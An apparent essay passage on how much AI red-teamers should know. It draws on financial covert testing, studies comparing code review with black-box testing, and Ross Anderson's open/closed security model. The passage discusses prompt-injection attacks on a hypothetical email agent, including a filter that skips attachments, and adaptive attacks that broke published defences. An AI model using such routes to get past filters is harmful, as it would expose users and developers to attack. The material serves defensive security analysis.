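Security tests differ in whether the defenders know about them. In an overt test, the organisation's IT staff know about it and can help. In a covert test, only senior management knows, so the organisation can see how staff respond to what looks like a real attack. NIST warns that covert tests are slow and expensive because the testers have to avoid notice, and that they miss many flaws because testers normally get in through the most basic weaknesses and don't check everything else. Overt tests are cheaper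 and more common, but they reveal less about everyday security because the staff are on the alert.

European financial regulators use tests in which the testers are well briefed and the defenders don't know they are being tested. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a guide to simulated attacks on the live systems of banks and other financial firms. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test. A separate company researches the firm and the groups likely to attack it, and the testers use this research to imitate those groups. The research may include searching the dark web, collecting employees' passwords, and sending people into the firm under false pretences.

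The defenders do eventually find out. In February 2025 the ECB announced that the framework now required "purple teaming", in which testers and defenders work through attacks together. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo such tests. The ECB (2025) notes in a supervisory guide that only the act and its technical standards are legally binding.

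In finance, therefore, a "blind" test is usually one that the defenders don't know about. The lab could test its email agent the same way, by giving attackers the system prompt and filter details and not telling the staff who watch for misuse about the test. Hiding the model's name from the attackers wouldn't help the lab find out whether those staff would notice an attack.

### Reading the code and attacking from outside

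Several experiments have compared testers who can read a program's source code with testers who can only use the program. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner studied nine versions of the same small website, each written by a different professional team in 30 hours for an earlier programming contest.

Finifter read the code of all nine in random order, spending between about 100 minutes and four and a quarter hours on each, and confirmed every suspected flaw by writing a working attack. The researchers then ran a commercial scanner, which attacks a website from outside without seeing its code. Finifter found 71 flaws and the scanner found 39, including 19 that both found.

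Nearly all of the overlap came from one version, written in Perl, that had no protection against cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser.

| Versions | Code review only | Scanner only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unprotected Perl version | 12 | 3 | 18 | 33 |
| The other eight | 40 | 17 | 1 | 58 |
| All nine | 52 | 20 | 19 | 91 |

In the other eight versions, a reviewer with the full source code found only one of the 18 flaws that the scanner found. Across all nine versions he missed 20, including eight in framework code (ready-made components that the teams had built on), which he hadn't reviewed. For another eight, he had found a similar flaw elsewhere in the same version, so he evidently knew what to look for but overlooked them. He may have lacked the skill or knowledge to find the remaining four.

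In a smaller experiment, *Static analysis versus penetration testing* (2013), Scandariato and colleagues had nine people look for flaws in two blogging applications. The participants found more flaws in less time with static analysis, in which a tool searches the source code for suspicious patterns, than by attacking the applications from outside.

The largest comparison had more complicated results. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) applied four techniques to OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. Only one of the techniques used the source code.

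| Technique | Uses source code | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-scanning tools | Yes | 823 | 142 | 1.17 |
| People exploring freely | No | 185 | 165 | 2.22 |
| People following a test plan | No | 37 | 32 | 0.69 |
| Automated attack tools | No | 23 | 17 | 0.55 |

The source scanners found by far the most flaws, but missed 210 that the other techniques found, including 187 of the more severe ones. The other techniques found only one of the flaws that the scanners did, an error page that revealed details of the system.

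The totals partly reflect how many people took part, since 62 students did the free exploration. Free exploration also had the highest hourly rate, which is a fairer comparison. Its lead on severe flaws depends on how the flaws were rated. The scanners had rated 233 flaws of one kind as highly severe, but Elder and colleagues downgraded them because each posed little risk. Under the original ratings, source scanning would have led by 375 severe flaws to 165.

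The rankings also change as tools improve. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, by Austin and colleagues, compared the same techniques on three other health-record systems. In that study, automated attack tools found the most flaws per hour, and only 2% to 26% of the source scanner's warnings were real, depending on the system. When Elder and colleagues repeated the work on OpenMRS, 98% of the source scanner's warnings were real.

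None of these experiments isolates the effect of having the source code, because they also varied whether people or programs did the testing. Finifter and Wagner compared a person who had the code with a program that didn't, while Elder and colleagues compared programs that had it with people who didn't. To measure that effect alone, researchers would have to give the source code to a random half of a group of testers and let everyone use whatever methods they liked. Nasr and colleagues' test of MELON comes closer, because it used the same automated attacker with and without information about how the defence worked, and the attacker did better with it.

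The software studies suggest that a briefing shouldn't replace attacks from outside. If the lab gives its attackers a long document about the email filter, they may spend three weeks looking for holes in the filter and never try the odd requests a curious stranger would.

### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders

Information that helps testers find flaws can also help real attackers. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included open design among their principles for secure computer systems, applying to computers what Kerckhoffs had said about ciphers. Advocates of open-source software later argued that somebody will spot each bug if enough people can read the code, while opponents replied that criminals can read it too.

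The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson proved in 2002 that the two effects cancel under standard assumptions about how testing improves software. His paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, starts from a program with many bugs, some easy to trigger and others rare. If a random test triggers a particular bug with small probability ε, the bug survives t tests with probability about e^(−εt). Testers therefore remove the easy bugs first, and progress slows as only the rare ones remain.

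In his model, rare bugs greatly outnumber common ones, so that the density of bugs with probability ε is about K/ε. The constant K depends on how good the code was to begin with, and a lower K is better. To get the expected number of failures in the next test, multiply the density by the chance that each bug has survived and the chance that the test triggers it, then add up over all values of ε:

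∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K/t

If K is 1 and each test takes an hour, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing will run about another 10,000 hours before it fails. This fits what engineers had observed in large systems, where reliability grew roughly in proportion to testing time.

Now suppose the company hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature systems. Over t hours, testers without the code remove only as many bugs as informed testers would in t/λ hours, so more bugs remain. But real attackers are also λ times slower at finding them:

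(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

The two factors of λ cancel, so the failure rate is the same as for the open program. They cancel only because testers and real attackers have the same information. The table applies the formula to all four combinations, with 10,000 hours of testing, K = 1 and λ = 5.

| Testers | Real attackers | Average time for a real attacker to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Have the source code | Have the source code | 10,000 hours |
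| Don't have it | Don't have it | 10,000 hours |
| Have it | Don't have it | 50,000 hours |
| Don't have it | Have it | 2,000 hours |

The company does best when its testers know the design and real attackers don't. The worst case is a leak after testing with people who knew little, because real attackers then need only 2,000 hours, compared with 10,000 if the testers had been informed. A company that keeps its design from the public therefore has a particularly strong reason to share it with its testers.

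However, a large group of uninformed testers can find more flaws than a small informed one. Suppose 50 employees each test a program for 1,000 hours with the source code, and then 20,000 customers each use a trial version for 500 hours without it. Even if λ is 100, so that one informed hour is worth 100 uninformed ones, the customers' ten million hours equal 100,000 informed hours, twice the employees' total. Similarly, a public contest with hundreds of uninformed attackers could find more flaws than a few well-briefed specialists would.

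### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson's result that open and closed systems are equally secure assumes that there are enough bugs for statistical methods to apply, that the bugs are independent and alike, that people find them at random, and that developers fix each one immediately. He offered the result as a way to identify which departures from these assumptions matter, and never claimed that the two kinds of system are equally secure in practice.

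Developers often don't fix bugs immediately. Anderson cites a study in which IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also put off installing updates, sometimes sensibly, because an update can stop a critical system from working. During such delays, anyone who publishes a flaw helps attackers more than defenders. But Anderson's group often found that companies ignored flaws until publicity forced them to act.

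Bugs can also be related, so that finding one helps people find others. Banks had protected cash-machine PINs for about 20 years with special processors that few people outside the payment industry had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had kept away both real attackers and the people who might have exposed the weakness while it was cheaper to fix.

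Results also depend on who does the testing. A program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, yet someone new may quickly find several bugs. Motivation matters as well, and Anderson thinks that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. In the early 1990s, Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, and German students who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption. Even with perfectly briefed contractors, a lab could learn less than it would from a public contest that attracts people with that much motivation.

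Defenders are worst off when a system has a huge number of rare bugs. Suppose it has a million, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one bug, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, but the chance that they include the one the attacker uses is only about 0.1%.

Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, concluded from this that publishing and fixing bugs may do more harm than good if bugs really are independent, a conclusion Anderson calls disturbing. Fixing one bug makes software hardly any safer, because so many others remain, but publishing it makes unpatched software trivial to attack.

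Language models may resemble this system. Participants in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge found tens of thousands of successful attacks, and blocking each one individually would not stop attacks that nobody had tried. Developers can do better if training a model on known attacks also teaches it to resist similar ones. But three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had retrained models in roughly this way.

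### When flaws are hard to patch

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that AI developers should learn from the security community's experience with openness. They concede that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but object that companies come to rely on the secrecy and that it shuts out people who would have found the flaws. NIST requires designs in its cryptography standards competitions to be fully public. Hall and colleagues mention that researchers' attack on SIDH, a published scheme, also broke SIKE, a leading candidate for quantum-resistant cryptography.

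They would like AI developers to state which threats a system doesn't protect against, set up clear procedures for reporting flaws, and stop penalising researchers who look for them. The terms of service for many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage such research.

Hall and colleagues also describe ways AI differs from other software. One is that publishing the measure used to train or judge a system makes that measure easier to game. They know of no good parallel to this problem in security. The organisers of CLAS 2024 hid their automated judge for a similar reason, but that reason doesn't apply to hiding the target model.

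A more basic objection is that many flaws in AI models are hard to fix. Hall and colleagues credit Sam Marks with suggesting that this may make AI more like biosecurity than computer security. A developer can often fix a reported bug in a web browser by correcting a few lines of code and sending out an update, but nobody can update the human body that way after someone publishes a method for making a virus more dangerous.

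AI models seem to fall in between. Evtimov and colleagues examined machine-learning products with millions of users and found that even routine measures such as patching were difficult to apply. Developers can retrain a model on the inputs that fooled it, but attackers adapt, a cycle the researchers compare to a game of whack-a-mole.

Anderson's formula can be extended to show why this matters. Suppose some flaws are impossible to fix, and that together they would cause U failures per hour for an attacker with full information. Testing does nothing to reduce them. If testers and real attackers have the same information, the failure rates are

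Open: K/t + U

Closed: K/t + U/λ

As before, secrecy makes no difference to the fixable flaws, but it divides the unfixable part, U, by λ. With 10,000 hours of testing, K = 1, λ = 5 and U at one per 1,000 hours, a real attacker needs about 910 hours to break the open system and 3,330 to break the closed one. More testing increases the advantage of secrecy because it shrinks K/t but not U.

This supports keeping information from real attackers, but not from testers. Uninformed testers would take longer to find the unfixable flaws, which the lab needs to know about so that it can restrict what its email agent can do. If the agent can't be trained to ignore every malicious email, the lab could at least require the user's approval before the agent sends a file to a stranger.

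The benefit also depends on how much the secret slows attackers down. A model's weights are a valuable secret, and a lab that publishes them can't take them back. Hiding the model's name is much less useful against anyone with plenty of queries. In the earlier example with 1,000 chats, it reduced a competent attacker's successes by only a tenth, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.1. At that value, secrecy would add about 80 hours to the 910.

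### What testers with deeper access can find

Evtimov and colleagues had full access to the systems they attacked, including the code and model parameters. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary software that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model failed to reject an invalid input, later models would act on data they weren't designed to handle. Making each model more accurate wouldn't have fixed this. Attackers without access might have noticed the strange behaviour, but would have had trouble working out the cause.

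The lab's email agent could have the same kind of flaw. Its filter might check the text of each message but skip attachments because the developers assumed another component would scan them. An attacker who reads the design would see the gap in an afternoon, but one who can only send emails may never try an attachment, or may give up after trying one that fails for some other reason.

In Anderson's model, the best combination is informed testers and less-informed real attackers. Labs get this when they brief government testers in confidence, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the UK AISI. But outsiders can't check the results. If the institute found few flaws, the public would have to trust that its testers had enough access and time. Hall and colleagues think that people who can't judge a technology themselves need institutions they can trust to do it for them. A tester's report is more useful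 to the public if it states what the company disclosed and what it held back.

Deeper access can also reveal defences that don't depend on secrecy. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component and parameter. They therefore recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a defence should demand far more effort from attackers than from the defender. The lab could tell its testers exactly how such a lockout works, and real attackers who found out would still have to succeed within the first few tries.
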